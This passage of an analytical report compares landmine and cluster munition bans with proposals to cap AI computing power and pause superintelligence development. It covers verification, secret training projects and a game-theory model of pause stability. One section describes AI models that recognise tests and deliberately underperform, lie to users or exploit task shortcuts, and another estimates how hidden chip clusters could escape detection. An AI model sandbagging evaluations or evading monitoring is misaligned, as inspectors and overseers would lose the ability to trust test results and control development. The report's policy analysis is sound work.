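The United States, Russia and China belong to neither treaty. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not. By that standard both treaties fall short. Only four of the 12 possible mine producers seemed to be active in 2025, but researchers found evidence of new cluster munition production in nine countries in the year to mid-2026. Israel, one of the nine, said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), but production has since resumed under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department.

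Parties to both treaties report on their own stocks, and only about half of the cluster convention's members file the required update every year. Campaigners do much of the outside checking and publish annual reports on both weapons. They want the bans to succeed, so their praise probably deserves a little less weight, but they also criticise members. Greece should have destroyed its mines by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, and the campaigners list both as violators. The official record of the mine treaty's members, in UNODA (2025), matches this finding.

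Under a ban, finding a mine shows that somebody broke the norm but, unlike finding an SS-20, seldom shows who. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the mine ban treaty, of laying mines along their disputed border, and Cambodia denied it. Armed groups laid mines in ten other member states in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 somebody used cluster munitions in northern Mali, which belongs to the cluster munitions convention, and researchers could not establish which side was responsible.

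Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since governments adopted it in May 2008. However, few members have fought another country's army since joining, so few have had much reason to want the weapon. The campaigners' 2026 report found that Ukraine, the one member of the mine treaty to have faced a full-scale invasion by a large neighbour, had been using antipersonnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

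It is harder to judge whether the stigma restrains states that have not joined the treaties. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that have not joined the cluster munitions convention, voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, and Russia cast the only other vote against. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty, so the treaty cannot have been the original reason. In late 2024, it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

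A planned shipment may soon test Bulgaria's promise, as a party to the convention, not to help others transfer or use cluster munitions. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, using private companies from Turkey, Bulgaria and the United States.

### A survey of arms control through history

Scharre and Lamberth's survey provides the broadest evidence that bans hold better than partial rules. They examined attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to recent treaties, and counted an attempt as a success if states actually held back in developing, building, deploying or using the weapon. Few cases were perfect, and some successes were temporary. They explain the results by how much governments wanted a restriction and how workable it was. Governments' desire for a restriction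 depends on the weapon's military value and how horrible people find it. Whether the restriction is workable depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it, whether others can tell if they do, and how many states have to agree.

Complete bans were typically more successful than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons largely held, while restrictions on submarine warfare and aerial bombing collapsed in wartime. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, and Britain responded by bombing German cities. A navigation error can break a rule that permits bombing but protects cities, though it could hardly break a ban on all bombing.

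Scharre and Lamberth prefer simple rules but point out exceptions. The mine and cluster munition treaties have complicated definitions, and the treaties between Washington and Moscow, including SALT I, START and New START, had complicated rules throughout. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the treaties between Washington and Moscow could work because only two parties had to agree, and because the rules governed weapons in peacetime, when governments feel less pressure to break them.

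The survey also finds that a rule's legal status made little or no difference. Countries broke binding treaties in both world wars and kept to some unwritten restraints. Governments held back mostly because they feared retaliation, and sometimes because of their own sense of what was acceptable.

### The rule or the weapon

Governments are more willing to ban weapons they don't need. This makes it hard to tell whether a ban lasted because it was a ban or because governments had little need for the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many of the successes involved weapons that were not particularly effective. The two earlier studies they build on, by Crootof and by Sean Watts, also treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

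An invented example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Suppose governments regulate 20 weapons, ten useful and ten nearly useless. They ban eight of the useless ones and two of the useful ones, and write partial rules for the rest. Suppose too that restraint lasts for 80% of the useless weapons and 20% of the useful ones, whichever kind of rule applies. On average, 6.8 of the ten bans would last, compared with 3.2 of the ten partial rules. Bans would succeed about twice as often, even though banning a weapon did not make restraint more likely to last.

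Chemical weapons are some evidence that the form matters too. They have real military value, because soldiers who expect gas have to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most armies have still avoided them.

Gas weapons also allow a comparison between a narrow ban and a broader one. The Hague Declarations of 1899 prohibited projectiles filled with gas but not the release of gas from canisters, and Germany exploited that gap early in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered both. In the Second World War Germany used gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. The broader rule probably helped, but by then the fear of retaliation might have been enough on its own.

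The survey is also hard to use for choosing between a ban and a cap. The partial rules that failed mostly governed how a weapon could be used during a war, and several of the peacetime treaties that Scharre and Lamberth treat as successes were caps. Their finding supports banning gas entirely over allowing it only against soldiers, but it is much weaker evidence that a limit of zero missiles will last longer than a limit of 100.

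### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

When Scharre and Lamberth published their survey in October 2022, no state had left the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first to leave the cluster convention. That summer, five states gave notice of leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and the notices took effect six months later. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates of the notices.

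| Country | Treaty | Notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five argued that they were leaving the mine treaty because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their security. Russia is not a party to the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The fear of retaliation that Scharre and Lamberth found so important was therefore missing. If Finland gave up mines, Russia would still have them, and Finland would lose only other countries' approval by taking them back.

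In UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker presenting the campaigners' findings called the five withdrawals deeply disturbing but accepted that they were legal, because none of the five states was at war. The treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice, but if the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters presumably wanted to stop governments from leaving when they most wanted mines. But the clause also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early, since it may not be able to leave once war starts.

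Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave the treaty this way. Instead, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. The campaigners consider this unlawful because the treaty applies in wartime and allows no unilateral exemptions.

The withdrawals have practical consequences. Poland and Finland plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

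### Whether stigma fades at a threatened border

Campaigners fear that each departure makes the next one easier. A press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) quotes a warning that Lithuania's exit from the cluster convention had already affected the mine treaty and could have a wider "domino effect". Less than four months after that exit became final, Lithuania and its neighbours gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, so the timing fits the warning. But these governments were all reacting to the same war, and might have made the same decision even if Lithuania had stayed in the cluster convention.

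The geography suggests that the threat from Russia mattered more than the example of other countries leaving. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and all except Norway have now left the mine treaty. No country outside this group has followed. Finland, which has by far the longest border of the six, had joined only in 2012.

Some countries have even joined recently. MAG, a charity that clears mines, lists Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga as new members in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The two Pacific states have no land borders to defend, so they gave up little. Lebanon joined despite having fought Israel repeatedly along its southern border. Living next to an enemy evidently doesn't always keep a country from joining, though Lebanon's army may never have expected mines to stop an Israeli invasion.

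The departures are also evidence about whether a ban succeeds because its rule is clear or because the weapon has little military use. The treaty's wording and the clarity of the norm did not change between 2012 and 2025, but these governments came to see mines as more useful. For them, a clear ban was not enough to outweigh a new military need.

Stigma may still have affected how countries left the landmine treaty. They announced their decisions, gave notice and waited six months, whereas Russia secretly developed a banned cruise missile. A government that lays mines while a member can expect criticism from other members and campaigners. For a democracy with allies among those members, leaving openly may well have been less embarrassing than violating the treaty.

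### Whether a cap on mines could have kept them in

Negotiators never tested a numerical cap, but they did consider exemptions. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked to keep using antipersonnel mines in Korea and to narrow the treaty's definition so that it would spare some US anti-tank weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that states favouring a ban overwhelmingly rejected the changes, and the United States did not sign. An exemption for Korea might have brought in the most powerful holdout, but it would also have set a precedent for Finland, Poland and every other country that distrusted a neighbour.

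A cap would have had to be very high to satisfy the states that left the treaty. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 km long, so one mine per metre would take 1.34 million mines. That is only a rough guide, since an army would leave some stretches empty and lay several rows in others. The 94 states that finished destroying their stocks destroyed about 585,000 mines each on average. If every state had been given a cap that suited Finland, a typical member could have kept its entire stock. Canada, which destroyed 92,551 mines, could have built more than a million new ones.

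The treaty already allows members to keep a small number of mines for training. Finland kept more than 12,000, one of the two largest holdings. Spread along its border with Russia, they would come to about nine per kilometre.

A treaty could have capped each country's landmines instead of banning them, allowing Finland a million and Canada none, for example, much as the adapted CFE Treaty set a separate ceiling for each country. Someone would then have had to decide which borders were dangerous enough to justify mines. Checking the totals would have required inspectors, which the ban does without, because campaigners can identify a mine from a photograph but cannot count the mines in an army depot. A cap would also have been least likely to hold in a war, when a government that expected to run out of mines would have an obvious reason to make more.

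The older restrictions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are the closest example of what a looser rule achieves. They permit antipersonnel mines under conditions, such as recording minefield locations, and the United States, China and Russia all accept them. They did not stop Russia from mining Ukraine, where mines and unexploded munitions may now contaminate almost a quarter of the country. The restrictions still bind Finland, Poland and the Baltic states and will apply to any new mines they lay.

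## Proposals to ban superintelligence by capping computing power

Campaigners can often identify a landmine from a photograph. Superintelligence would be much harder to recognise because it is defined by its ability, as an AI substantially smarter than humans at every kind of mental task. An inspector could not detect it by looking at the computers it ran on, since ordinary AI systems use the same machines. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban would have to work before the banned thing exists.

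In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. The statement sets the permitted number at zero, as the INF Treaty did for the missiles it covered, but does not specify what inspectors should look for.

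A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They chose strict limits because they think AI developers are not on track to keep superintelligence under control. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the biological weapons ban, which depends on why a laboratory holds its microbes, the MIRI draft avoids having to establish a developer's purpose, partly because a developer might create superintelligence by accident.

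The draft mainly counts computation. Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, measures how much computation this took. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The European Union's AI law also uses a compute threshold, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

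### Ceilings and local zeros in the draft

The draft adds several other limits to its class ban on superintelligence. It measures groups of chips in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| What the draft limits | What it allows | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | None | Class ban |
| Training a new model | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² | Ceiling on the size of each run |
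| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² | Ceiling on the size of each run |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites | Local zero |
| Training methods in runs above 10²² FLOP | Only those on an approved list | Local zero |
| Making AI chips | Only at monitored plants, with a possible limit on yearly output | Local zero and optional ceiling |
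| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Some with monitoring, the rest forbidden | Ban on an activity |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to each training run separately, so a country could carry out any number of smaller runs, but a single larger one would break the rule. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty similarly limited each American and Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. Lawful and unlawful training look much the same from outside a data centre, so somebody has to count the operations in each run, as they would under any ceiling.

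Developers had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The INF Treaty could require governments to destroy their missiles, but anyone can download many of these models, and nobody can recall the copies. The draft lets people keep using these models but restricts further training. It doesn't require anyone to destroy chips.

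For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation before the run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The lower threshold works like the tonnages above which chemical plants are subject to inspection.

The draft's most important local ban is its rule against keeping clusters of more than 16 H100 chips outside declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own more. Governments would have 120 days to move every larger cluster to a declared site and list its chips, with serial numbers where available. After that deadline, 50 linked chips in an undeclared warehouse would be a violation. Governments would also update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

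Chips at the declared sites could lawfully keep running existing models, but the same chips could train a forbidden one. Inspectors might use cameras, measure electricity use or rerun a sample of the declared work to see if the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

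### How large a secret project would have to be

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends their arithmetic to larger hidden clusters and to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, as an arbitrary example of a much bigger project. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find, according to the draft |
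|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips might break the cap in less than two weeks without anyone noticing. But with the algorithms of 2025, its model would only be comparable to those people could already download. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, it would need about 32,000 chips, and other countries would probably notice the building and its electricity use. Large violations are easier to detect than small ones, much as with extra warheads under New START.

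The comparison with missiles no longer holds once a secret AI project succeeds. Nitze expected hidden INF missiles to lose their value over time, but a trained AI model is a computer file, so its owner can copy it, store it and use it years later. Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, other governments could not tolerate even a small violation that produced one.

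New chips are easier to track than those already scattered around the world. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC's factories need. Inspectors could follow chips from these factories to declared data centres, as American inspectors followed missiles from the gate at Votkinsk. But China's chip industry is growing, so the longer governments waited, the more factories inspectors would have to watch.

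### Better algorithms as displacement

Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union could add warheads without adding launchers. Similarly, AI developers under a compute cap could improve their models by using computation more efficiently. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before.

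At that rate, three years of progress would multiply the value of each operation by 3³, or 27. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips can finish in a week and which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as the largest run allowed at the start.

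Secret projects would get easier too. The 10,000 hidden chips that needed 3.2 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP could train an equally capable model in about six weeks.

The estimate describes past progress, and it may be too low now that AI systems do some of the research themselves. After three years, the computing power allowed under the cap could do eight times as much if efficiency doubled each year, or 125 times as much if it rose fivefold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

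The draft would let the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, which makes them far easier to adjust than the INF Treaty's ban. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. A country that had found better algorithms could therefore use its veto to restore the old thresholds.

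The other response is to restrict the research. The draft covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for spreading training across many small sites. It also covers better AI chips, since more efficient ones would let a hidden data centre use less electricity. A technical division would decide which projects could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden work.

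Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general ability. It would be hard to tell which research meets that condition, because a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. The biological weapons ban has the same dual-use problem.

Research is also much harder to detect than a data centre, as Gessert and Cover would have expected. A new algorithm may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the United States and China could interview them, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors could also check the training runs they approved for methods missing from the list of permitted ones, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

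Governments have kept track of scientists before. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet nuclear researchers find peaceful work so they would not sell their knowledge. Those scientists had a reason to cooperate, but researchers in a secret state programme might not. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews, which could help it hide such a programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people before a defector revealed its scale. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft, but without it the compute cap would lose most of its effect within a few years.

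### Whether inspectors could test capability instead

Developers could not get around a direct limit on capability by using better algorithms or different chips. But inspectors can only test a model after somebody has at least partly trained it. By then a dangerous model might already be running, or somebody might have stolen a copy. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

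The draft does use some tests. During an approved run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. This would give warning if models under the cap were becoming more capable than expected.

A test result is hard to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested, because it might then hide an ability that it would use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite documented cases in which models lied to users or exploited unintended shortcuts in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

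An invented example shows how much it could matter if models deliberately do badly on tests. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a model exceeds a capability limit. The test catches nine out of ten models over the limit and never wrongly flags one below it. If the model passes, the inspector's estimate should fall to about 2%. But if half the models over the limit recognise the test and deliberately do badly, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 12%. Inspectors did not have this problem when measuring SS-20 missiles, because a missile cannot change its length in response to an inspection.

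Tests could catch some violations, since a model that displays a forbidden ability is proof of one. But a test that finds no forbidden ability would not be enough to replace limits on chips and training.

### A pause that starts later

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a different agreement called Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) says that under this plan the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The plan would also include a complete ban on training outside audited clusters.

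The MIRI draft would stop development before AI could automate AI research, and it would forbid much of that research. Plan A would make research transparent and allow AI to become far more capable before the pause. That would preserve more of AI's benefits, but a government that cheated during the pause would have expert-level AI to help it. Inspectors would probably have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as look for new ones.

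Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long such a pause could last if each side expected the other to cheat whenever it benefited from cheating. Gan's model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so total computing power doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

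If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, 81% of its progress initially comes from ideas spreading from the leader and the rest from its own research. The leader's ideas help less as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag. That gives the leader up to 12 months to discover the project and restart its own.

If the follower waits a year before cheating, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower has four times the computing power and can catch up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The time to respond to a secret advance therefore shrinks even while both sides keep to the agreement.

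### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then gives each country a score for every outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side catches it in time, both race and it gets 1.0. With a chance *p* of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be at least 32%. The pause can therefore discourage cheating even if most secret projects would succeed. A government that feared extinction would presumably want far fewer of them to succeed.

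Monitors in the model discover a secret project at random, at an average rate of *m* discoveries a month. Their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so when they have less time they need a higher rate, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. With Gan's chosen cost of 27*m*, enough monitoring stays within that limit only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost the countries more than the pause was worth.

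The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a secret project | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
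| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

At 31.8 months, the example's 36-month pause is nearly over, and from then on the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would need cheaper monitoring than the basic example, or some other way to slow a secret project.

These dates illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that some of the values behind the scores are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to reach AI better than any human expert. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

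Higher risks can make an agreement more valuable but also harder to sustain. Gan also tested the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race has a much higher chance of ending in disaster, 80%. At first, a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

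In the model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps growing. A ceiling on the number of chips should therefore slow the decline, and a complete freeze would stop it if algorithms did not improve. The MIRI draft would allow the Executive Council to limit yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout. A ban on superintelligence might last longer if it were combined with a numerical ceiling on chips.

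### What governments would give up

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of sensitive information. They would allow exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. But the world would still lose, possibly for decades, whatever more capable general models might have contributed to medicine or science.

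They answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Experts disagree about that number. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most gave a lower chance. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably prefer better defences and closer regulation to a halt.

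The two main parties would also make different sacrifices. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, while China would have to accept staying behind for as long as the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so they insist on a joint halt. In Gan's model, the bargain could be sensitive to the share of control over AI that the leader expects to win in a race. If that share were 55% instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation could be sustained only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would end in month 2.9.

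Other countries would have less say than the United States or China. They could join the agreement but would at first have no seat on the Executive Council, and countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips from members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives its members unequal rights, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it. Scher and colleagues expect that American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions if necessary, would lead nearly every country to join. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt its work.

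Inspection might be the hardest part to accept. Foreign inspectors would need to see code and training data that companies treat as trade secrets, and to have some access to data centres that armies and intelligence agencies use. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer visits, but a government that wanted to hide a project might well choose such a site. American agencies resisted Soviet visits near secret facilities in 1987, and a data centre could reveal far more than a missile depot. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm from exposing secrets.

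A government that tracks chips, training runs and researchers could also use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Only people who expect superintelligence to arrive soon and obey its owners would find that comparison persuasive, and the institute itself thinks it would probably obey nobody.

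### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI risks but have not agreed to limit capability or computing power. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

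The American and Chinese governments use different names for their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one of an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A treaty banning superintelligence would therefore need to define the term carefully, or it might seem, in official American usage, to ban all AI.

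Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help with a later agreement, because governments would need common measurements before setting limits. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

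Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not limit what anyone may build. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

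Meanwhile, the United States is trying to restrict China's computing power without a treaty. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Export controls may slow a follower, and in Gan's model a slower follower gives the leader more time to respond. But they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make it harder to count the world's chips later. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

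### American bills to slow capability growth

American legislators have proposed both bans and ceilings. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill goes further than the 2025 statement and the MIRI draft, which would both allow development to resume once it was safe enough.

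The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would let officials set a limit later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Limiting inputs would resemble the MIRI draft's compute cap. Limiting the growth of capabilities would depend on tests, with all their difficulties. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

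Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI uses, they would be about five times as efficient by the end of that delay. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but neither directly addresses the pace of development.

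On 7 December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for this purpose. Independent verifiers would check the companies' monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

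A cap set as a share of a company's computing power allows more computing power as the company's total grows. Suppose a company may use 20% of its computing power for self-improvement, and its total doubles every six months, as in Gan's model. After a year, that 20% is four times as much computing power. To hold the amount steady, the state would have to cut the share to 5%. The California bill allows for some adjustment by having the state's emergency services office revise the caps every quarter.

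## Bans on particular uses of AI

A cap on computing power applies to every large AI model, whatever people do with it. A narrower ban would forbid only one use of the models, such as letting a machine decide whom to kill. Scharre and Lamberth, whose survey of past arms control found that complete bans held best, think a ban on military AI would have to be narrow like this. Armies today would disagree about which software a rule of "no AI" covered, whereas armies in the Second World War understood what "no gas" meant. A ban on all military AI would also forbid too much. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to armies in the late 19th century promising to fight without industrial technology, when the railways that carried passengers could also carry troops. Many military uses of AI are just as ordinary, such as predicting when an engine will need repair.

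Governments have regulated some products of industry, including exploding bullets and poison gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think they could do the same with some uses of AI. For a technology that is still changing, they recommend defining a ban by what the weapon is intended to do. Their example is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which governments added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1995. Because the ban doesn't depend on a laser's power or wavelength, engineers can't get around it with a new design. It also lets armies use "dazzlers", which blind people only briefly.

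The ban on blinding lasers is a single success, and armies gave up little because dazzlers do much the same job. A rule about intent can also be hard to verify. The ban on biological weapons depends on purpose too, so Soviet officials could describe their weapons laboratories as vaccine research. An engineer can at least measure a laser, but the important part of an AI weapon is usually software, and a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one. How easily a ban can be verified therefore depends on whether a violation shows in the weapon itself, in its use, or only in its code.

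### Banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the same convention that bans blinding lasers. Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the others.

*Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, would forbid using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Governments would also refrain from making or stockpiling weapons they could not use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures, much as members of the landmine treaty keep some mines.

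The second part would cover all other autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to limit what types of target a weapon could attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times. They would also need a way to switch it off in time. The weapon could not significantly change its mission through machine learning without a person intervening.

The draft contains no numbers, even though it requires a limit on the number of attacks, because the right limit depends on the circumstances. A weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean might need few restrictions, but using a weapon with so few restrictions over a city would be unlawful. The ban also changes less than it may seem to, since existing law already forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons. Unlike with the class bans on INF missiles and landmines, an official has to judge how a weapon would perform before deciding whether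 it is banned.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a definition by consensus. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had urged delegates in August not to weaken the definition in the draft report.

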